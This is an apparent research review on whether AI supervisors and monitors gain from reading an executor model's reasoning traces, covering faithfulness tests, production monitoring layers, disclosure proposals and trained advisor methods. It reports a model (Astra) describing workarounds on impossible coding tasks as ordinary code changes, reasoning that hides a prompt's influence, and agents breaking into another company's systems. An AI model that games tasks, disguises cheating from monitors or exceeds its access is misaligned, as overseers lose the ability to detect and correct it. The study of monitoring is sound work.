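Wang and colleagues' health task gives an idea of how often reasoning fails to report an influence. The 2.6B Ouro model answered correctly in only 8 of 260 runs without a guess from the user, but in 165 of 260 when the user offered the correct answer as a guess. The guess must therefore have caused at least 95% of those 165 correct answers, so the monitor's score is close to an ordinary detection rate. The monitor scored 55% when it saw only the reasoning. So in a little under half of the cases, either the trace didn't reveal the guess's influence or the monitor overlooked it.

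OpenAI observed the same failure in Astra. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on independent medical grounds. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate, but the milder wording made Astra's cheating harder to spot.

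A test with a hint can detect only some kinds of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman describe two other tests. Researchers can alter the reasoning trace and check whether the model's performance drops, which shows whether the model was using the reasoning at all. They can also reword the trace while keeping its meaning. If performance then drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader couldn't see.

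The main argument for trusting reasoning traces is that models have to write down the relevant reasoning on hard tasks. Many models can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so when a problem needs more, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can read them too. OpenAI's results for Astra fit this argument. Monitors generally did better when the traces were longer, and on several tests the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed among longer traces of similar length. OpenAI also found that when a task requires written reasoning, Astra doesn't seem able to hide it.

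However, the argument covers only reasoning that the model has to write down, and models need to write down less and less. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more reasoning without writing it down when they are better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent, although they measured this only through imperfect proxies.

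A hard task can also contain an easy mistake. Repairing a date parser may take pages of reasoning, but assuming that the dates are in UTC takes almost none, so an executor could do it without writing the assumption down. The argument is more reassuring about misbehaviour that takes planning, such as long and careful sabotage, than about oversights and small acts of deference.

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can also make the reasoning less revealing.

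### What OpenAI's own monitors read

OpenAI's production monitor reads its agents' inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with several layers. The first is a set of activation probes, which check the numbers inside the model, rather than its text, for warning signs. A model then reviews the run, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally humans respond. An outside supervisor can't see the raw reasoning or the activations.

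OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. Internally, the monitors can page staff, who can stop the work.

The number of alarms is a serious constraint when monitoring tens of thousands of tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning a reasonable user would strongly object to the model's actions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73. A monitor with a 17% false-alarm rate, roughly the level implied by OwlSight's average score, would raise about 9,000 false alarms on the same number of tasks. OpenAI's monitor also raised minor flags on 13.6% of Astra's tasks, but its severity ratings let staff attend to the few dozen serious ones first.

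The best-known practical case for reading an agent's reasoning is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's later analysis, which Yan and colleagues cite, a reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitor was running at the time. However, this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and a monitor that saw only the agents' actions might also have detected such a severe act.

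### What developers could disclose

An outside developer can't measure the value of reasoning it never sees, so it depends on what the model's maker publishes. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that the leading AI companies disclose five things:

1. Access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators and governments, along with the relevant details of the model's architecture.
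2. A legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model would assign after calibration against human ratings.
3. Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, from before and after the later stages of training.
4. The share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitoring system in standard tests.
5. Uplift, the improvement in monitoring when the monitor can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

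Each of the five depends on the one before it. For example, if a model stops writing down its reasoning, how legible that reasoning would be no longer matters. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidates on how informative and practical each would be, then chose these five.

They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. None of the three discloses all five items, but each has been disclosed by at least one company. On uplift, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare monitors that read the actions, the reasoning or both, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test. The companies use different tasks, conditions and scores, so a developer can't use these figures to work out which company's executor would have the largest drop in monitoring performance if its reasoning were hidden.

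Outside evaluators also have limited access to models' reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It wanted to know how often Astra's reasoning mentioned that Astra might be in a test. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

Davies and Bearman hope that publishing these measurements will make companies reluctant to let them get worse. They acknowledge that Astra is a discouraging example, because OpenAI reported the decline, drew much criticism and released the model anyway.

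Uplift is the most useful of the five for someone choosing a supervisor, but the figure depends on which monitor the company used. If that monitor was weak, the figure could overstate how much the reasoning would help a strong supervisor. Davies and Bearman ask companies to explain how the monitoring set-up they tested differs from the one they run in production. A developer would also need to know how strong the tested monitor was compared with the supervisor it plans to use.

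## Does reading the reasoning help a supervisor judge correctness?

An executor can be honest and still get the task wrong. In published tests, reading the reasoning sometimes made supervisors better at spotting such mistakes and sometimes made them much worse. The effect depended on which model wrote the reasoning, which model read it and what other evidence the supervisor had.

### How a trace can help or mislead

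A trace can show where a run first went wrong or expose a guess, as the sentence about UTC does in the date-parser run. Sometimes it even contains the right answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, describe a model that was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958. In its reasoning, the model had noted that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer, for the first import. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied models that abandon their answers under pressure in a conversation. On one set of questions, when Qwen3-32B first gave way, its trace still ended with the correct answer 51% of the time.

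But a wrong argument can persuade a supervisor that overlooks the same fact as the agent. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a toolkit for building websites. One kind of database query was supposed to reject any value other than True or False, so the agent added a check for those two values. But the programming language Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check lets it through. If the agent argued in its trace that only True and False could now pass, the argument would sound right to any supervisor that overlooked this quirk.

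A trace also contains errors that the executor later fixed, and a supervisor may object to one even though it no longer matters. Extra material can make the important part harder to read. *SeekJudge* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents read the decisive screenshot less well when also given other screenshots from the same run.

### The same answers with and without the reasoning

Tu and colleagues ran the most direct test. One model answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, and other models judged its answers, first without its reasoning and then with it. The judges had to respond "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. They had no tools and could not reason before giving a verdict.

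The table shows results for short factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered only 23% correctly. The last two columns are recalculated as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
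| Llama3-70B | 54% → 41% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63% → 76% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The two weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers after reading an argument for them. The stronger judges, DeepSeek and Claude, accepted far fewer, but they also rejected many more correct answers. Claude's overall accuracy rose mainly because three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which favored a stricter judge. If half of the answers had been correct and Claude had made each type of error at the same rate, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek's would still have risen slightly, from 73% to 76%.

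The gains also mostly disappeared when better models wrote the answers. For answers by Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, only one of the six comparisons with these three stronger judges showed a gain, of 3.4 points.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning misled every judge. Claude accepted 12% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 56%. GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when it is wrong. A supervisor that cannot look up a fact has little basis for rejecting a confident claim about it.

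On easy tasks, a judge can have high accuracy despite this problem. On school mathematics questions, where Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time, showing its reasoning to a Qwen3-8B judge raised the judge's accuracy from 75% to 95%. But with the reasoning, the judge accepted 99% of answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones. On a balanced set of 140 answers to harder mathematics problems, five of the six judges became less accurate when they saw the reasoning.

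The judges also reacted to text that had nothing to do with the answer. Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each trace. On a set of factual questions where 45% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24% to 1%. When the same statements came at the end of the trace, GPT-4o accepted 39%. A trace that digresses early could therefore lead a judge to reject a correct answer.

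These judge models are at least a year old, and an advisor that thinks before it replies might resist more of this. The judges also had nothing to check the reasoning against, whereas an advisor could check an agent's reasoning against the tool results recorded during its run.

### Judging agent runs and code

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that operate Android phones. People labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, and the same judge assessed them with and without the agent's reasoning. The judge saw the actions and three screenshots in both cases, so its view without the reasoning was close to the action view.

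| Evidence besides the actions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 screenshots | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 3 screenshots and reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 3 screenshots and lists of on-screen elements | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| 3 screenshots, lists of on-screen elements and reasoning | 84.1% | 89.9% |

The reasoning made no difference to Qwen's accuracy and added 1.7 or 3.2 points to GPT-5-mini's. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the people who labelled the runs had also read the agents' reasoning. GPT-5-mini was more accurate still, at 91.2%, with sixteen smaller screenshots and no reasoning. On these tasks, more screenshots were at least as useful as the agent's reasoning. Both judges were among the models that had produced the runs, so the test doesn't show how much a stronger supervisor would gain.

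Seeing the reasoning seems to matter more when judging web agents. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that when judges couldn't see the agents' unaltered reasoning, the share of successful runs they recognized fell by up to 13 percentage points, probably because some actions are hard to interpret without it.

In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same coding problem. They did better when they saw the full responses, including comments and explanations, than when they saw only the code. This appears to conflict with Tu and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. A judge that must pick one of two responses can't accept both, so reasoning that makes every response look more convincing does less harm. A supervisor reviewing a single run has no second response to compare it with. The explanations were also written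 for a reader, so they may be clearer than a raw trace.

Guo and colleagues had six models review single runs by a GPT-5.4 agent. The reviewers, all from older or smaller model tiers than the agent, could accept a patch, reject it or say they were uncertain. Most of the faulty patches left out something the task required. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of these omissions from the patch alone. None of the six did best with the full record of the run, which consists of the patch, the tool steps, the logs and sometimes a summary. Qwen-32B caught only 17% of omissions with the full record. That record is closer to the action view than the full view, so the result is about the volume of evidence rather than the reasoning. But a raw trace would add more text, and the missing requirement may never appear in it.

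Guo and colleagues also tried giving the reviewers an organized list of requirements and possible omissions, which nobody had checked. On 32 runs, GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the faulty patches but rejected 86% of the sound ones. As with Claude and the factual questions, the extra material made the reviewer more suspicious of everything. (A small study by Song (2026), *Cross-Context Review*, found no reliable difference between reviewing with the full production history and reviewing the finished work alone, though some of its records could not be verified.)

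Some reviewers find the mistake and approve the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A reasoning trace that pointed out the defect would not have helped in those 16 cases, because the reviewer had already identified it.

### A verifier that ranks better from the answer alone

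Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, provide evidence that abandoned ideas in a trace can make the result harder to judge. Their verifier is a small network with about 2 million parameters. For each mathematics problem, a model writes eight solutions, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final answer.

The verifier uses the model's *hidden states*, the numbers inside the model as it writes, rather than its text. It samples them at the end of each reasoning step. Li and Zhu trained one version on hidden states from the whole output, including the thinking, and another on hidden states from only the answer segment that follows the thinking.

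They report two measures. The first is the share of problems on which the chosen solution was correct. The second, the *ranking score*, is the chance that the verifier scores a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem. A verifier that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

| Model that wrote the solutions | What the verifier read | Chosen solution correct | Ranking score |
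|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full reasoning and answer | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer segment only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Full reasoning and answer | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer segment only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

The answer segment gave better results for both models. Accuracy improved slightly, and for the 4B model the difference is within the variation between training runs. Ranking scores improved much more, especially for the 4B model.

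Li and Zhu's explanation is that a model may explore a wrong hypothesis, or detect an error, before it corrects itself. A hidden state from that moment reflects the temporary problem rather than the final answer. The model has made the correction by the time it writes its answer segment.

However, the hidden states of the answer segment can give a verifier more information than the output view, which includes only the words of the answer. The model computes these hidden states with the whole trace in its context, so they can contain the results of the reasoning even when the verifier skips the trace. The experiment therefore can't show that hiding the trace from an ordinary supervisor would do no harm.

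The verifier's design may also exaggerate the problem. It averages over all the steps it reads, so a long stretch of abandoned ideas can dilute the final steps. A language model reading the text can recognize and ignore a claim that the executor withdrew. The averaging verifier also needs access to the executor's internals, which outside developers lack for the leading commercial models. It returns a score but no advice. Li and Zhu tested the two versions on only two small models and one mathematics benchmark.

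### When training rewards only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training makes the reasoning more useful to an outside reader in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning traces before and after.

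The first step was to remove any explicit statement of the answer from a trace, leaving a cleaned trace $t'$. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then had to work out the answer twice, once from the question $q$ and the trace together and once from the trace alone. The trace counts as *sufficient* if both attempts give the same answer:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(q,t') = \hat{y}(t')\,\big]$$

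where $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer, and the result is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the trace contains everything needed to reach an answer, the question should add nothing. The average of this measure fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks.

Yu and colleagues also cut the traces short at different points and checked whether the model's answer was already fixed. By this measure, the answer became less dependent on the reasoning on 19 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

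On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations that a reader could check. On a task of transforming a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model apparently didn't need the reasoning for those tasks, so nothing in the training kept it informative.

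This means that a model's success at a task is weak evidence that its trace explains how it succeeded. A supervisor that finds only a vague plan can't use it to confirm the answer, but shouldn't treat the vagueness as a sign that the answer is wrong. Visible errors call for the same caution, because rejecting work over a flaw in its trace would throw away many correct answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 31.6% of the correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces, and more than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

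The sufficiency test is stricter than a supervisor's job in one way, because a supervisor always has the task as well as the trace. It is also lenient, since a trace can pass while skipping steps or leading to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues mainly studied small models trained on one kind of puzzle at a time, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. They found that a little training on good examples of reasoning beforehand improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without reducing accuracy.

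### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have shown the same advisor the same agent run with and without the executor's reasoning and then measured whether the task succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues come closest, but they measured verdicts rather than task success.

Better verdicts don't guarantee better results, because a supervisor matters only through what happens next. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studies the simplest case, in which the model tries again whenever a verifier flags its work. If the second attempt always replaces the first, the change in the success rate is

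$$\Delta S = (1-p)\,c\,r - p\,f\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of work that was already correct, $c$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. A second attempt fixes flagged wrong work with probability $r$ and spoils flagged correct work with probability $b$.

Suppose that $r$ is 30%, $b$ is 15%, and Claude's detection and false-alarm rates are those from the factual questions. If the executor is right 23% of the time, as Qwen3-8B was, reading the reasoning raises the benefit of supervision from 16 points to 20. If the executor is right 80% of the time, reading the reasoning lowers it from 3.1 points to 0.3.

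Advice is harder to predict than this, because the executor can ignore it or act on part of it. A suitable experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose an executor with downloadable weights, so that its raw reasoning is available, and a stronger advisor. Use tasks with hidden tests of the final result.
2. Pause each run at fixed points, such as after the executor has read the relevant files and again just before it submits. Save the files, the conversation and the reasoning. Keep the runs that are going well along with those that are going badly.
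3. Ask the advisor for advice from the action view and, separately, from the full view, with the same instructions and length limit. In a third condition, replace the trace with one from another run of the same task, to check whether any benefit comes from this run's reasoning or just from having more text on the subject.
4. Return each piece of advice to a copy of the executor and let it continue from the saved point. Let another copy continue without advice.
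5. Run the hidden tests on every final result, and count the runs that the advice rescued separately from those it spoiled. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts fixes and regressions this way for programs that a second model has reviewed.

The executor must keep its own reasoning in every condition, because deleting the trace from a transcript that both models read would change the executor's behaviour as well as the advisor's. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's past thinking raised its average score on 80 tasks from 0.63 to 0.72. An experimenter who deleted the trace for both models could wrongly attribute an effect like this to the advisor.

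The main measure is the success rate with full-view advice minus the success rate with action-view advice. Dividing this difference by the gap in success rate between the stronger model alone and the executor alone gives the share of that gap that depends on seeing the reasoning. The experiment should also vary the strength of both models, since Tu and colleagues found that a reasoning trace could help or mislead the same judge depending on which model wrote it.

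If about half of the continuations succeed, an experiment would need roughly 1,570 independent continuations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Starting every condition from the same saved points should reduce that number, because each condition would then have the same mix of hard and easy tasks. With 150 independent runs per condition, the number in ARIA's SWE-bench test, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

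## What can make up for reasoning the supervisor cannot see?

A developer who can't get the executor's reasoning trace can still improve the supervisor in two ways. The first is to train it on what executors do after they receive its advice, so that it learns which remarks help and makes better use of the evidence it already has. The second is to give it new evidence by letting it inspect the files, accounts or applications that the executor is working on.

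### Training a critic on what happens next

In October 2026, Polezhaev and colleagues, at the AI company Nebius, introduced a training method called Caddie. It trains an advisor with 4 billion parameters, which they call a critic, and leaves the executor unchanged. One round of training goes like this:

1. The executor starts a task, and the training program pauses it at a random step (on question-answering tasks, somewhere in the first ten).
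2. The critic reads the run so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the paused run, adds one critique to each, and lets the executor finish them all.
4. Each critique earns the final result of its own copy, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A critique in the wrong format earns −1 without a run.
5. The program adjusts the critic so that it becomes more likely to write the critiques that beat the group's average, and less likely to write the others.

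The size of the adjustment depends on how a critique's reward $R_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 copies succeed, each successful critique scores about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If all 16 copies get the same result, the program discards the group because it cannot rank the critiques.

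Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong. The reward also depends on whether the executor acts on the critique, so a perceptive critique does the critic no good if the executor ignores it. Luck affects the reward too, because the executor might have succeeded or failed whatever the critique said. Polezhaev and colleagues tried averaging five continuations per critique instead of using one, but final performance was similar, so they kept using one, which takes less compute.

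The method works only if the program can restart a run from the middle. When the executor is searching a fixed set of documents, the program can do this by replaying the earlier steps. In a software task, it may have to restore files and running processes, and a task that involves outside services may be impossible to restore exactly. The reward can also teach the critic to do the task itself. After a few hundred training steps on self-contained mathematics problems, the critic began writing out solutions for the executor to copy.

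After training, the executor decides when to consult the critic, up to three times per run. Timing still matters, as it did for ARIA. In one test with a single consultation at a fixed step, moving the consultation from step 3 to step 4 raised the 4B executor's success rate from 17.8% to 30.9% with the same critic.

### How much of the reasoning Caddie's critic sees

What the critic sees depends on the task. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts, the executor must give a reason of up to 60 words before every search or answer. The critic gets the same history as the executor, including these reasons. The reasons are much shorter than a typical reasoning trace, but one could easily include a remark like the date-parser executor's sentence about UTC.

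On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the executor also writes reasons, but the critic's prompt omits them. The prompt contains the task, the actions so far, the current observation, the permitted actions and any earlier critiques. The critic sees slightly less than it would in the action view, because it also lacks the earlier observations.

Training the critic helped a great deal even with this limited view. The 4B executor succeeded in 23.8% of ALFWorld runs alone, 20.2% with an untrained 4B critic and 49.7% with the trained one. With Kimi K3, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an untrained critic, the executor succeeded in only 30.2%. So a critic can give useful advice without seeing the executor's stated reasons. The test doesn't show how much hiding them affected the results, because Polezhaev and colleagues didn't train a second ALFWorld critic that could read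 them.

### Why strength alone is not enough

The same comparison on MuSiQue covers four executors. They searched 20 supplied passages for each of 200 questions, with eight runs per question. The 4B critic trained only with the 4B executor. The table gives success rates.

| Executor | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
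| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3's advice helped the two weakest executors but hurt the other two, one of which was Kimi K3 itself. The trained 4B critic helped all four. With the smallest executor, Kimi K3's advice recovered 45% of the gap to Kimi K3 working alone, and the critic's recovered 149%.

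Working alone, though, Kimi K3 did worse on these questions than Qwen3.8-27B, so in that pairing the supervisor was the weaker model at the task. The set-up may not have suited Kimi K3, because the context limit was only 8,192 tokens and an answer had to match a reference answer almost exactly to count. The trained critic had also been trained on questions from the same benchmark, while Kimi K3 had not.

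The gains were smaller when the executors had to search Wikipedia. The trained critic raised the 4B executor from 10.4% to 21.1% but added only 0.8 to 6.2 points for the three larger executors.

Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the critic they had trained on Wikipedia questions on unfamiliar tasks, where it had no advantage from practice. They used it, without further training, on DeepDive (hard web-search questions) and on two customer-service settings from τ³-bench. With Qwen3.8-27B as the executor, the critic raised the score by 1.0 point on DeepDive, 7.8 on retail tasks and 3.7 on airline tasks. Kimi K3's advice raised the retail score by 9.4 points, more than any other critic's, but lowered the score by 7.0 points on DeepDive and 11.9 on airline tasks. The trained critic's gain on DeepDive is well within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that it did no harm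 there.

### Opposite advice for small and large executors

On DeepDive, the 4B executor tended to stop before it had found enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions about what to search for. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from advice to stop and answer. A supervisor that always recommended another check would therefore help the 4B executor but distract Qwen3.8-27B.

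In one of these runs, the executor had to find the title of a 2019 paper about computer networks. Its search had already returned the right title when an untrained 4B critic told it to verify an author's university affiliation. The executor used the rest of its budget on that check and never submitted a valid title. In a matched run, the trained critic gave the executor the title and told it to answer.

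The pattern comes from runs in which the executor chose when to ask and the critic chose what to recommend, so the critic may have given different advice on harder questions. Polezhaev and colleagues compared the advised runs with unadvised runs on the same tasks, which only partly removes this problem.

An executor's reasoning trace might show directly whether it is ready to answer or still uncertain. Without the trace, a supervisor has to infer this from the searches, which the trained critic seems to have learned to do fairly well. The critic had never been trained with Qwen3.8-27B, so it can't simply have memorized that model's habits. It must have detected from the run itself that the evidence was already there.

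### Other ways to train an advisor

A developer can train an advisor without access to the executor's weights. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to advise commercial models available to them only through an API. They reward the advisor for the whole attempt, whereas Caddie compares critiques that start from the same point in a run. They also trained advisors with cheap executors and then paired the advisors with expensive ones. They estimate that 200 training examples would require about 32,000 calls to the executor, costing thousands of dollars with a leading model.

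Their tax advisor reads the executor's first attempt at a tax calculation before it gives advice, so its view is close to the output view. On its own, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the calculations right, compared with 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one. The same trained advisor raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 tax cases, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

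In the paper's coding test, the advisor received the executor's latest actions and results every five steps, and its goal was to reduce the number of steps without reducing the share of issues solved. An untrained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of issues solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. After the advisor was trained, the average was 14.4 steps and the share solved returned to 61.2%. With the same advisor, Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a saving of 17%. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the saving for Flash. All the issues came from a single software library.

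A reward for the whole run doesn't show which piece of advice was at fault. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds more specific feedback. After a flawed run, another model reads the complete record, including the outcome, and suggests where the advice should have been different. The advisor then learns from some of those corrections as well as from the reward.

Choosing the right corrections is the main idea. Suppose an executor searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. Advice to look up the number would fix the failure. More detailed advice about searching might also be sensible, but it would change nothing, and learning it could make the advisor's other advice worse. So the training program asks how much the original advice affected the advisor's own prediction of the executor's response:

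$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid \text{with advice}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{without advice})\big]$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the executor's actual response, and $\pi$ is the probability the advisor assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The program keeps a correction only if the size of $c$ exceeds a threshold, which it sets by measuring the effect of irrelevant advice from other tasks. It also keeps corrections for moments when the advisor had said nothing. The calculation needs no extra runs or access to the executor's probabilities.

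Agrawal and colleagues trained advisors with 8 billion parameters on BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software tools over several turns. The advisors read the executor's messages, tool results and tool definitions, which is roughly the action view.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash as executor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained 8B model | 56.1% | 54.2% |
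| Untrained copy of the executor | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 8B model trained on rewards only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| 8B model trained on rewards and selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Picking the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so the selection accounts for much of the gain. In a training run that Agrawal and colleagues examined in detail, the advisor also learned to withhold advice more often. It gave none in 24% of its turns early in training and in 44% late in training.

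In one category of BFCL-v3, as in the date-parser problem, the executor lacks information it needs and should ask for it. With Claude as the executor, this was the only category in which the trained 8B advisor (59.2%) scored lower than an untrained copy of Claude (62.1%). With Gemini as the executor, the trained advisor won by almost ten points. General ability may matter more when the task is to notice missing information, but two pairings are too few to establish that.

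*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains a small advisor by imitation. A strong model first describes the executor's failures on practice tasks, and the training process groups those descriptions into a fixed list of errors and remedies. The executor then attempts every practice task under several strategies. A teacher model that sees the correct answers and the records of these attempts writes the advice that would have helped most, and the advisor learns to write that advice from the task alone.

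This advisor gives its advice before the executor starts and never sees the run. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes no difference to it, but it also can't respond to anything that happens. An 8B version raised the score of a commercial financial research agent from 52.9% to 56.6%, slightly above the 56.0% of the agent's own high-effort setting, and cost 37% less per query than that setting. (Koyluoglu works for Samaya AI, which makes the agent.) On WebShop, the success rate of a 4B executor rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

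The four methods differ in what they learn from and what they need:

| Method | What the advisor learns from | What it reads when advising | What training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddie (Polezhaev and colleagues) | Success of runs that continue from the same point | The run so far, with or without stated reasons | Restoring a run at its midpoint |
| Advisor Models (Asawa and colleagues) | Reward for the whole attempt | The task, a first attempt, or recent actions and results | API access to an executor |
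| AdviSD (Agrawal and colleagues) | Reward for the whole run and selected corrections | Messages, tool results and tool definitions | API access and a model that reviews failed runs |
| Hindsight advice (Koyluoglu) | Advice from a teacher that sees the answers | The task only | Graded answers and runs under several strategies |

### What carries over to a stronger supervisor

Most of these advisors are smaller than the models they advise, sometimes by a very large factor, so they can't be helping through greater general ability. They seem to contribute knowledge of the task and of how executors fail at it. A stronger supervisor may also lack that knowledge, which would explain why advice from capable models that weren't trained to advise had such mixed effects.

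My guess is that a strong supervisor would also gain from the same kind of training, since it could combine this knowledge with better judgement. Polezhaev and colleagues trained only 4B critics and don't know how the method behaves with larger ones. The advisor also needs to have something to learn. Asawa and colleagues found no significant improvement when they trained an advisor for ordinary mathematics problems, which were already familiar to its executor.

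Some of what an advisor learns applies only to the executor it trained with. Agrawal and colleagues swapped their two trained advisors, so that each advised the other's executor. Both still did better than advisors trained on rewards alone, but worse than the advisor that had trained with that executor. A developer who replaces the executor may have to retrain the supervisor to get the full benefit.

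Few developers can train the strongest commercial models in this way, so the most capable supervisors are the hardest to adapt. However, a developer can give the supervisor a list of the executor's usual failures, and there is some evidence that this works.

### Letting the supervisor look for itself

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested a critic that can inspect the environment. Their main test, AppWorld, has an agent write code that operates simulated phone and web applications. The critic works as follows:

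1. A program restores a copy of the applications as they were at a chosen step of the run.
2. The critic receives the task and the run so far, with instructions to stop pursuing the task and check the work. It may look up anything in the applications but must not change anything.
3. It judges whether the work so far is correct. If it finds a problem, it writes a critique and one corrected action.
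4. The executor receives both and continues. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the executor gets no message.

This critic can check the executor's reports itself, whereas Anthropic's advisor depends on the executor to carry out checks. If the executor reports that it has sent a message, for example, the critic can open the messaging application and look.

Li and colleagues compared the critic with three other kinds of help. In the first, an advisor reads a note on the agent's common failures on other tasks. In the second, a stronger model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) chooses the next action. In the third, the agent reflects on its own progress. For each kind of help, a separate program learned when to step in, either during the run or by rewinding a finished one. The table shows the gains in percentage points with Gemma-4-31B as the agent, first for rewinding and then for help during the run.

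| Kind of help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor with a note of past failures | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
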